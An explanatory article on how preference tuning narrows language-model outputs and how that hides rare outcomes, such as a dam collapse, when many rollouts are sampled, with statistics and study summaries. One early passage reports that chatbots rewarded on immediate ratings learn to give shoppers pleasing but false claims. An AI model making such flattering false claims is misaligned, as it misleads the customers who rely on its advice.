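# Output diversity loss from preference tuning and its effect on sampling rare outcomes

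## Why many rollouts are drawn, and how many a rare outcome needs

A language model writes text by randomly picking one word or piece of a word after another, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Most models in public use have also gone through preference tuning, which is further training that raises the probability of answers raters like. After this tuning, their answers tend to be more alike, which is called output diversity loss. This hardly matters to someone who wants one good answer, but it may matter a great deal to someone who asks the same question a thousand times hoping to see rare answers.

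A practical reason to draw many rollouts is that language models are now used to predict the results of actions. Given a description of a situation and a candidate action, the model writes the resulting state as text, which may be a web page, a program's output or a person's reply. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls such a system a text world model. In *R-WoM* (2025), a system for agents that operate computers, the model simulates several steps ahead for each candidate action, a reward function scores each path, and the agent takes the action with the best score.

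Raters can also judge answers by their consequences during training. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise shoppers. Raters who judge such advice immediately may reward a pleasing but false claim, such as that a television has 8K resolution. In the proposed remedy, hindsight simulation, a model simulates what happens after the customer acts on the advice, and the rater sees that outcome before rating the advice. In a study with 200 participants, the regret rate was 23% with a chatbot trained this way and 64% with one trained on immediate ratings.

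The outcome in that study was simply whether the item met the customer's requirement. Most actions could lead to several outcomes, so simulating only one can mislead. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who can ask $90 or $80. If the model predicts only the most likely reply, the buyer accepts either price, so the seller asks for $90. But if buyers accept $90 with probability 0.6 and $80 with probability 0.9, the expected revenues are $54 and $72, so $80 is the better price. To estimate such probabilities, Pham and colleagues run the same action from the same saved state 50 times, group similar replies, and take each group's share of the 50 as its probability. In their negotiation benchmark, a baseline that averaged 30 sampled futures per action reached a customer utility of about 256, compared with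 206 for a single predicted future. On another benchmark, the same baseline did worse than an agent that made no predictions.

So the simulations are not reliable forecasts. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) collects several findings that language models are unreliable simulators of text environments, and one that planning with a prompted world model can work worse than planning without simulation. A more modest use is to draw many simulations and search them for a consequence that someone ought to check.

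### Where the probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any prompt it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The sampling software draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(x₁, …, x_T | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(x_T | prompt, x₁, …, x_T−1)

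Training sets these numbers in stages. Pretraining adjusts the model to give high probability to text that people wrote. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) explains that this amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of text to the model's, a penalty that gets large when the model gives very little probability to real text. The result is a base model, which continues documents and may or may not answer a question.

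Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on examples of good answers. Preference tuning follows, traditionally through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model is trained to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Many models also get reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

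Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of its training data. Preference tuning instead scores answers one at a time, and only a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model constrains the proportions of different answers when the same question is sampled a thousand times.

A rollout is one continuation, sampled from the model, that describes how events unfold after an action. Two rollouts almost never have exactly the same wording, so they are counted by outcome class, which groups all rollouts that end in the same kind of consequence. The probability of an outcome class is the sum of the probabilities of its continuations.

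### The dam example

Suppose a city halves its dam inspections, and someone asks a model what happens over the following years. The possible outcomes fall into four classes, with invented probabilities that drop by a factor of about ten from each class to the next.

| Outcome class | Probability | Chance of at least one in 50 rollouts | Rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
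| No notable effect | 0.90 | over 99.9% | 2 |
| Costly repairs | 0.09 | 99% | 32 |
| Partial failure with evacuation | 0.009 | 36% | 332 |
| Collapse | 0.001 | 4.9% | 2,995 |

The last two columns come from one short argument. If an outcome class has probability p, a rollout misses it with probability 1 − p. If the rollouts are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the expression that *CITE* (2026) uses for answers not yet seen when one puts the same question to a model repeatedly. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

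1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Requiring this probability to be at least 0.95 gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For collapse, p is 0.001, ln 0.05 is −2.9957 and ln 0.999 is −0.0010005, so n is 2,995 after rounding up. With only 1,000 rollouts, the chance of missing it is 37%. For small p, the required n is close to 3/p.

The formula applies only if the rollouts are independent, as they are when each is a fresh request with the same prompt and settings. If one asks for fifty futures in a single conversation, each later future depends on the earlier ones, so the formula no longer applies. This dependence may make a rare outcome easier or harder to sample.

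An outcome this unlikely matters because it can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose repairs cost the city $1 million, a partial failure $20 million and a collapse $1 billion. The expected loss is 0.09 + 0.18 + 1.00 = $1.27 million, almost four fifths of it from collapse. Yet 95% of batches of fifty rollouts contain no collapse, and the average loss over those batches is about $0.27 million. Even a batch that contains a collapse may not help a reader much. In the system of Pham and colleagues, the software that picks the action receives descriptions of only the two most probable responses, plus a probability for what remains, so a single collapse in fifty rollouts would count toward the average but would not be described.

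### What zero collapses in n rollouts bounds

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, for example when a surgeon with no deaths in a series of operations wants to know how high the risk of death could still be. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend using 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for an event's probability after n patients without the event, for n above 30. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the hit-rate formula solved for p instead of n.

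Fifty rollouts with no collapse give an upper limit of 5.8%, which is 58 times the stipulated probability of 0.1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 rollouts with no collapse, and no finite number lowers it to zero.

The limit is also not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such upper bounds in a decision out of caution may backfire. Multiplying 5.8% by a billion dollars would put the expected loss from a collapse at $58 million, and a city that did this for every imaginable disaster could never change anything. They recommend starting from what one already knows, which here might be the failure record of similar dams. Priors meant to be neutral give different answers. After fifty rollouts with no collapse, the expected probability is 1.9% under a uniform prior and 1.0% under the Jeffreys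 prior, another standard choice.

The 3/n limit covers only one outcome, named in advance. For M named outcomes at once, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give the limit ln(M/0.05)/n at the same confidence. With twenty named outcomes that is 6/n, so reaching the same limit takes only about twice as many rollouts. Outcomes that nobody thought to name are harder, and a standard tool for them is the Good-Turing estimate, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews. It estimates the probability that the next sample will show a new outcome as the fraction of samples whose outcome occurred exactly once. If fifty rollouts give 45 with no effect, four with repairs and one partial failure, the estimate is 1/50.

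This estimate has two weaknesses for a search of this kind. It gives the total probability of all unseen outcomes, which, as Colombi and colleagues point out, does not distinguish many extremely rare outcomes from a single moderately common one. It also depends heavily on how the texts are grouped into outcomes. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that leaving paraphrases as separate items inflates the estimate. If each of the fifty texts were treated as its own outcome, every outcome would occur once, and the estimated chance of something new would be 100%.

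### The world, the base model and the tuned model

The p used so far could be any of three probabilities: how often such dams really collapse, how often the base model's rollouts end in collapse, or how often the tuned model's do. The formula uses the probability in the distribution being sampled. Suppose that the real probability and the base model's both match the table, and that preference tuning has cut the tuned model's probability of collapse to 0.0001. The real risk is unchanged, but a search with the tuned model needs 29,956 rollouts, compared with 2,995 for the base model.

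Assuming that the base model matches the world is generous, because a base model fits the distribution of text, and people probably write far more about a dam that breaks than about one that stands for another year. How far the tuned model departs from the base model has to be measured. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe post-training as pushing undesirable responses into the tails of the output distribution. They mean outputs such as unsafe replies. A sober account of a dam collapse need not be undesirable in that sense, but the worry is that post-training makes it rarer too.

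*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that accounts for the difference between a model's distribution and the true one. The method draws samples from a model and builds a set of answers that should contain the true answer with, say, 90% probability. Since the model may never have produced the true answer, the set can include a special label that stands for every answer not sampled. The guarantee applies to the true distribution because the method is calibrated on cases with known answers. A city with one dam has no such cases, so thousands of rollouts without a collapse bound the model's probability of generating one but don't bound the probability that the dam will collapse.

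### Finding an outcome and estimating its probability

Dorman and colleagues distinguish rare event estimation, which measures how likely the events are, from exploration, which examines what they consist of. Exploration needs only one rollout that contains a collapse, since a single plausible account of, say, a blocked spillway is enough to send an engineer to look. Estimating the probability of collapse requires many such rollouts. With 2,995 rollouts, the expected number of collapses is three, and the standard error of the estimate is about 58% of the probability itself. Reducing that to 10% takes about 100 collapses, or about 100,000 rollouts.

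*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of samples needed for an event with probability 10⁻⁵ at around a million. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) observes that when an output has probability p and fewer than 1/p samples are drawn, the sample average is almost always zero, whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton ran small models on more than four billion random inputs to get reference values for outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

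There are also shortcuts for finding a rare outcome that don't work for estimating its probability. A prompt that asks how the dam came to collapse will produce a collapse on the first try. The account may be worth reading, but the 100% hit rate doesn't show how likely a collapse is. Any method that makes rare outcomes come up more often changes their frequencies in this way, so a probability estimate has to correct for it.

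### Diversity and coverage

Diversity is how much a set of samples differ from one another. Coverage is the share of the outcomes in some reference distribution that the samples include. Diversity can easily increase while coverage stays the same. For example, fifty rollouts about the dam could be set in fifty different towns, with different subplots and formats such as newspaper columns and council minutes, but all end with either nothing happening or the city paying for repairs. A measure of vocabulary would rate this set as highly diverse, but it covers only two of the four outcome classes, which two one-line rollouts could also cover.

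Nonsensical rollouts also raise diversity. If ten more rollouts describe impossible events, such as the reservoir turning to glass, the set becomes more varied but contains nothing new from the reference distribution. Verine and colleagues point out that measures that ignore the reference, such as those based on entropy or distinct words, can be high even for samples that look random. Their alternative is recall, the proportion of the reference distribution that the generated samples cover.

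Recall can also be misleading when the outcomes of interest are rare, because it weights each outcome by its probability. The fifty rollouts above have a recall of 99%, but they cover only half of the outcome classes and include neither the evacuation nor the collapse.

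## How much preference tuning narrows a model's outputs

Measuring recall requires a reference distribution, and nobody has one for a question such as what would happen if dams were inspected less often. Researchers therefore mostly measure diversity. They sample several answers to the same prompt, compute how much the answers differ from one another, and compare the results before and after tuning. The usual measures respond mainly to differences among common answers, so a model could stop producing a rare outcome entirely with little change in its score.

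### Measures of diversity

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the simplest measures count how many different n-grams a set of answers contains. Longer answers contain more of them by chance. Recent studies correct for this by dividing the count, U, by the number of different n-grams one would expect from T random draws out of a vocabulary of V items:

U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

The result depends on wording alone, so a collapse told in stock phrases adds little.

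Embedding distance measures meaning more directly. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the average distance between all pairs of answers. If the dam collapses in one of fifty rollouts, only 49 of the 1,225 pairs (4%) include that rollout. Even in those pairs the distance may be small, since both texts are about the same dam. A related score uses a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It distinguishes outcomes better, because "the dam held" contradicts "the dam failed", but it is still an average over pairs.

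*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes measuring diversity as an effective number of different answers, so that a set with a score of m is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the N × N matrix of similarities between N answers, divided by N. If any two answers are either identical or completely dissimilar, the eigenvalues are the shares of the different answers, so a rare answer adds very little to the score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) gives an example with four classes, one of them rare, where the score is about 3. It generalises the score to a family, (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), in which an order q below 1 gives more weight to rare items. The original score is the limit as q approaches 1.

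The table applies these formulas to the dam example, assuming for simplicity that rollouts in the same outcome class are identical and rollouts in different classes have nothing in common. The last column removes the collapse class and scales up the other three to replace its share.

| Measure | All four outcomes | Without collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | 0.182 | 0.180 |
| Vendi Score | 1.43 | 1.42 |
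| Vendi Score of order 0.1 | 3.27 | 2.65 |

The first two measures give almost the same value for a model that never predicts a collapse and one that predicts it once in a thousand rollouts. Using an order of 0.1 reveals the loss, but only if the sample is large enough to contain collapses. At low orders, the value also rises when answers of the same class vary slightly.

The branching factor measures variety per token. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) defines it as exp(H/N), where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over outputs and N is the output length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means that the next token is on average as unpredictable as a draw from three equally likely ones. If a single word in a 200-token rollout decides what happens to the dam, removing the dam's collapse from the possible outcomes changes the branching factor by less than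 0.01%.

### Early reports

In 2022, people experimenting with OpenAI's text-davinci-002 noticed that it gave nearly the same answer every time to odd questions, and that when asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it often answered 97. This became known as mode collapse. OpenAI had not used RLHF, the suspected cause, on that model. An early reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that the company had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, and reports more mode collapse in it than in an RLHF model.

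In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, once with supervised fine-tuning only and once with RLHF on top, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. RLHF made the summaries of a given post much more alike, both in wording and by embedding distance, but did not meaningfully change how often they contradicted one another. Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity, which Kirk and colleagues attributed to using measures designed for short texts. A stronger penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model reduced diversity further, although one might expect it to protect diversity.

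### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of 7-billion-parameter models from the open Olmo 3 family to find which stage of training narrows their outputs. One is the base model. Three are Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and three are Instruct models, which answer directly. Each set of three has one checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning, one from after DPO, and one from after a last stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The other six, called RL-Zero, were made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

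The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value, and most had 500 prompts. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6, removed any written-out reasoning, and scored the remaining text. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
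|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi Score, measured in effective answers out of a possible 16, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it ended at 1.3, so 16 answers had hardly more variety than one. The score for stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. The wording became more varied. The n-gram score of Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as their embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so measuring only vocabulary would have suggested that tuning had made the stories more diverse.

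Preference tuning is therefore one of several causes. In the Think models, DPO removed 4 points after supervised fine-tuning had removed 62. In the Instruct models, DPO removed 23 points, more than a third of what was left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the data. Think's fine-tuning examples were about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

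The comparison has two limitations. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think checkpoint, so its 38-point loss is what remained after the new data restored some of the variety (a median of 40% of what Think had lost). No checkpoint has DPO applied directly to the base model, so DPO's small effect in Think may only mean that little variety was left to remove.

The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce diversity much. But that training mainly rewarded results that a program can check, so it doesn't show how training on preferences alone would affect diversity. The RL-Zero models also gained less in quality, solving 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

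Karouzos and colleagues conclude that suppressing Think's written-out reasoning did not restore the diversity of its answers. Their scores support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Summary quality dropped sharply without the reasoning, so some of that variety may reflect poor summaries.

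### How far the branching factor falls

Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, two families of open models, using 50 outputs per prompt. Over whole outputs, tuning typically made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller. The largest drop they reported, from 12 to 1.2, applies only to the beginning of the output.

Even halving the effective number of options at each token divides the effective number of 100-token continuations by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Most of the lost continuations would have been different wordings of the same events, though, so this figure is a poor measure of how many outcome classes disappear.

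The first few words of an answer may strongly influence the rest. In one experiment, a base model wrote the answers, but a smaller tuned model supplied a single word wherever the base model gave no next word a clearly higher probability than the others. Most of these insertions came early, and they were enough to lower the branching factor. The branching factor rose when a message partway through a simulated task reported an event that upset the plan, though it rose less in heavily tuned models. Writing an unexpected event into a rollout may therefore produce more varied continuations.

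Which training stage reduces diversity more depends on the model. On story writing, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, by 42.3%, and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In a separate set of public checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, then lowered it only to about 2.17.

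### How much of the lost variety was errors

Some of the variety lost in post-training had no value. A base model often writes programs that don't run, and the many ways they fail count as diversity. If post-training removed only failures, a search for rare outcomes would lose nothing.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether tuned models' answers become less diverse only because fewer of them are wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, they computed the embedding distance over all 16 answers and again over only the correct ones. Any decline that remains among the correct answers is genuine narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

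| Task | Share of the decline that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of 16 answers right, and those correct answers contained 1.7 effective answers. Think and Instruct got far more right, about 15 of 16 for Think, but their correct answers contained only 1.3 to 1.6 effective answers. As a result, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4.

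Simulating the consequences of an action seems closer to following IFEval's instructions than to writing a program that must pass fixed tests, though this is a matter of judgement. IFEval's instructions set requirements such as length or format but leave the content largely open, so very different answers can all be correct. Simulation also has no answer key. Graders who mark rollouts against what usually happens will mark a dam collapse as an error, and a filter built on those marks would remove the rare rollout that the search is meant to find.

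Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, make the most favourable case for tuned models. They argue that only the diversity of usable answers matters, and they measure it as the number of different valid answers divided by the number of samples. They applied this measure to 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input, and two programs count as the same if their outputs match on every input. For 100 story prompts, they used a language model to judge quality and similarity instead.

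By this measure, preference-tuned models had more diversity than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone. The tuned models' valid programs were less varied, but there were so many more of them that the number of distinct valid programs was higher. With invented numbers, if a base model generates 100 programs, of which 20 are valid and 18 of those are distinct, it scores 0.18. If a tuned model generates 100 programs, of which 90 are valid and 45 of those are distinct, it scores 0.45, even though half its valid programs are duplicates.

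This is a good reason not to treat a base model's raw diversity as useful. However, the number of rollouts needed to find a usable example of a rare outcome depends on the share of all rollouts that are both usable and contain it. Suppose that 30% of a base model's rollouts about the dam are usable and that one in a thousand of those ends in collapse. We would then need about 10,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one usable collapse. If all of a tuned model's rollouts are usable but only one in ten thousand ends in collapse, we would need about 30,000. In this example, the base model needs fewer rollouts as long as more than 10% of its rollouts are usable. A tuned model can therefore produce more distinct usable answers overall and still need more rollouts to produce a particular rare one.

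Raters also reward things other than correctness. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared generated book reviews with readers' reviews on Goodreads for 742 books. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the readers' averages for individual books spanned the whole range, while the tuned Llama 2's averages were mostly above 0.85. A harsh review can be accurate when many readers disliked the book. In programming tasks, Wu and colleagues found that the narrowing was partly beneficial because it favoured correct and efficient solutions. They suspect that training on human preferences causes both effects. If so, tuning may tend to remove answers that describe unpleasant outcomes, such as a dam collapse.

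### What sixteen samples can show

Most of these numbers describe common answers. Sixteen samples have only a 1.6% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand outcome, and an outcome that doesn't appear in them could still plausibly have a probability as high as 17%. Running 500 prompts doesn't help, because each prompt has its own rare outcomes and the diversity scores are averages. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can show that a distribution has narrowed but not which perspectives it has lost.

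The sampling settings also exclude rare outcomes. Both Karouzos and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p. Suppose again that a single word determines the dam's outcome, with the probabilities from the dam example. At the p of 0.95 that Karouzos and colleagues used, the sampler would keep at most "no notable effect" and "costly repairs". It could never produce partial failure or collapse, whether the model was base or tuned. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much of a rare outcome's probability remains after tuning.

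Larger samples exist for much simpler questions. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, asked OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, another open model, for random choices such as a die roll or a prime number under 50. They used 15 such tasks and 100 lead-in phrases, some playful and some formal, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each phrase. In a sample of 2,000, an option with a probability of one in a thousand should occur about twice.

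The base models' distributions varied widely with the phrase. After supervised fine-tuning, they were nearly identical across phrases and closely matched one of the base model's existing distributions. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the options that made up the top 90% of that distribution. By the end, the probability on those options was about 43% higher than in the base model for OLMo 2 and 28% higher for Tulu 3, which left less for the remaining options. This concentration did not appear in the task with the most options, picking a random integer from 1 to 500.

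Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring unlikely outcomes directly, but die rolls are very different from disasters. The finding about lead-in phrases may be more useful for searching for rare outcomes. Rewording the question can noticeably change the distribution sampled from a base model, but on these tasks it made almost no difference after supervised fine-tuning.

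## How a small sharpening removes most of a rare outcome's probability

Sixteen samples per prompt are too few to measure how preference tuning affects an outcome that occurs once in a thousand rollouts, but we can predict the effect from the training objective. The objective has an exact solution, a formula for the distribution that perfect training would produce. In that formula, a small difference in reward produces a large difference in probability.

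### The distribution that preference tuning aims at

The drift penalty in RLHF compares the model with a reference model, usually a copy of it from before this stage. Let p_ref(y) be the probability of an answer y under the reference model, R(y) its reward, and p the distribution of the model in training. The objective is to maximise

E_p[R(y)] − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ p_ref), is the average of ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over answers drawn from p, and β sets the price of each unit of it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, go through the standard solution. The whole expression equals −β × KL(p ‖ p*) plus a constant, where

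p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible p is p*. DPO has the same optimum.

Z cancels when we compare two answers:

p*(y₁)/p*(y₂) = p_ref(y₁)/p_ref(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

If two rollouts have equal rewards, tuning leaves their relative odds as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Otherwise, the odds change exponentially with the reward gap. A gap of 2.3β (β times ln 10) changes them by a factor of ten, and a gap of 4.6β by a factor of a hundred. So if every rollout that ends in a dam collapse scores 2.3β below the others, tuning cuts the probability of collapse from 0.001 to about 0.0001.

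This is a small gap by the standards of preference data. Reward models usually assume that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual β between 0.01 and 0.1, and shows that the optimum raises the raters' preference shares to the power 1/β. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before tuning, the tuned model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time at β = 0.1. An answer becomes ten times less likely relative to the other if just 56% of raters prefer the other at β = 0.1, or 50.6% at β = 0.01. Even a slight preference for or against stories about disasters would therefore make them much more or less common.

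### What the penalty charges for losing a rare outcome

The KL penalty does little to preserve rare outcomes, because it is averaged over the tuned model's own answers, and an outcome the model never produces adds nothing to that average.

Suppose training removed dam collapses and scaled up the probabilities of the other three outcomes so that they summed to 1. Every remaining answer would become 1/0.999 times as likely, so the penalty would be β × ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001β. The penalty for removing the most common outcome, which has probability 0.9, would be 2.3β, about 2,300 times as large.

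Pretraining uses the divergence in the other direction, so it penalises a model heavily for missing things that people write. GX-Chen and colleagues also solved the tuning objective with the penalty reversed, and concluded that β and the rewards affect diversity more than the direction does, since either version can concentrate on the best-scoring answers. But the direction can matter a lot for a rare outcome. If collapses score 1 below everything else and β is 0.1, then by their formulas tuning makes a collapse about 22,000 times less likely under the usual penalty, but only 11 times less likely under the reversed one.

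### A preference for familiar text

Rare outcomes can lose probability even if raters have no opinion about dams. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour text that sounds familiar, whatever its content. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to find easily processed text more truthful. They call this typicality bias, and measure familiarity by the log-probability of the text under the base model:

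R(y) = R_true(y) + α × ln p_ref(y)

Here R_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. When we put this reward into the formula for p*, the new term becomes exp(α × ln p_ref(y)/β), which is p_ref(y) to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the p_ref(y) already there gives

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ × exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal real quality, tuning therefore raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ and renormalises them. This sharpens the distribution whenever α is positive, because γ is then above 1. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would contain the bias, so more preference data would not remove it.

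Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more familiar response tended to be rated more helpful. α was 0.57 when they used Llama 3.1 405B to measure familiarity and 0.65 when they used GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A difference in familiarity of one standard deviation raised the odds of the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%.

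Equally correct responses can still differ in quality, however. A clearly written response may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α measures a reasonable preference. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was more probable in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. Most of those datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so better answers may account for some of the excess over 50%. In one of them, the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

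For rollouts of equal length, we also have to divide Zhang and colleagues' fitted α of 0.57 by the number of tokens before using it in γ = 1 + α/β. They fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, which is that average times the number of tokens. With 200 tokens, α becomes 0.00285, and γ is only 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.285 at β = 0.01. Without the division, γ would be 6.7 and 58. To get a γ of 2 at β = 0.01, the texts would have to be just 57 tokens long. These figures are rough, since a reward model may respond to familiarity more or less strongly than HelpSteer's raters did.

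### The dam example with γ = 2

Setting γ to 2 means squaring each probability and dividing by the sum of the squares. For the dam, the squares are 0.81, 0.0081, 0.000081 and 0.000001, which sum to 0.818182. The table assumes that all rollouts have equal real quality and that each outcome can be told in the same number of ways.

| Outcome class | Base model | γ = 1.285 | γ = 2 | Rollouts for a 95% chance at γ = 2 |
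|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notable effect | 0.90 | 0.948 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Costly repairs | 0.09 | 0.049 | 0.0099 | 302 |
| Partial failure with evacuation | 0.009 | 0.0026 | 0.000099 | about 30,000 |
| Collapse | 0.001 | 0.00015 | 0.0000012 | about 2.45 million |

Squaring the probabilities makes a collapse 818 times less likely, so the number of rollouts needed rises from about 3,000 to about 2.45 million. The most common outcome becomes only a tenth more likely, and a reader of fifty rollouts might not notice any change. The milder exponent of 1.285 still makes a collapse 85% less likely and raises the number of rollouts needed to about 20,000. At 1.03 the reduction is only about 17%, so the effect depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has measured for whole rollouts.

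Drawing more samples from the tuned model doesn't correct the estimate of expected loss. With the costs used earlier, the expected loss drops from $1.27 million under the base model's probabilities to about $13,000 under the squared ones. Averaging the losses over billions of rollouts from the tuned model would give a very precise estimate that was almost a hundred times too low.

### Outcomes that can happen in many ways

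Sharpening acts on whole texts, and an outcome class contains many texts. Suppose that an outcome has total probability m, divided equally among k texts. Each text has probability m/k, and after sharpening its weight is (m/k)^γ. The weight of the whole class is then

k × (m/k)^γ = m^γ × k^(1−γ)

With γ = 2, this is m²/k. If k is the same for every outcome, it cancels, so the table could ignore it. But a collapse might be told in ten times as many ways as the other outcomes, because water may flow over the top or erode the foundation, at night or during a festival, with or without a warning. Its weight then falls by another factor of ten, and finding it takes about 24.5 million rollouts. If writers describe collapses in stock phrases, so that k is ten times smaller than for the other outcomes, finding one takes about 245,000 rollouts. When the texts are not equally likely, the same formula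 holds with k as an effective number of texts, computed like a Vendi Score of order γ from each text's share of the class.

Sharpening can even reverse which of two outcomes is more likely. Suppose that one opening sentence has probability 0.4 and a single continuation, while another has probability 0.6 divided equally among ten continuations. Squaring the probability of each whole text gives the first opening a weight of 0.16 and the second a weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, so the opening that was less likely accounts for 82% of the samples. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) sharpens a base model's whole-text probabilities to improve its reasoning, and describes this shift toward openings with few but likely continuations as an advantage. The shift may help with a mathematics problem by steering the model away from steps that rarely lead anywhere, but in a search for rare consequences it makes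 disasters with many possible causes less likely to be sampled.

### Whether the objective or the training is responsible

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that we should expect training to reduce diversity even when it works correctly, because p* is itself concentrated. They give two reasons. When rewards differ and β is small, p* heavily favors answers with slightly higher rewards. At β = 0.001, which they call common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference model. When rewards are equal, as when a program marks every correct answer 1, p* keeps the reference model's odds between those answers, so a good but unlikely answer stays less likely than the others.

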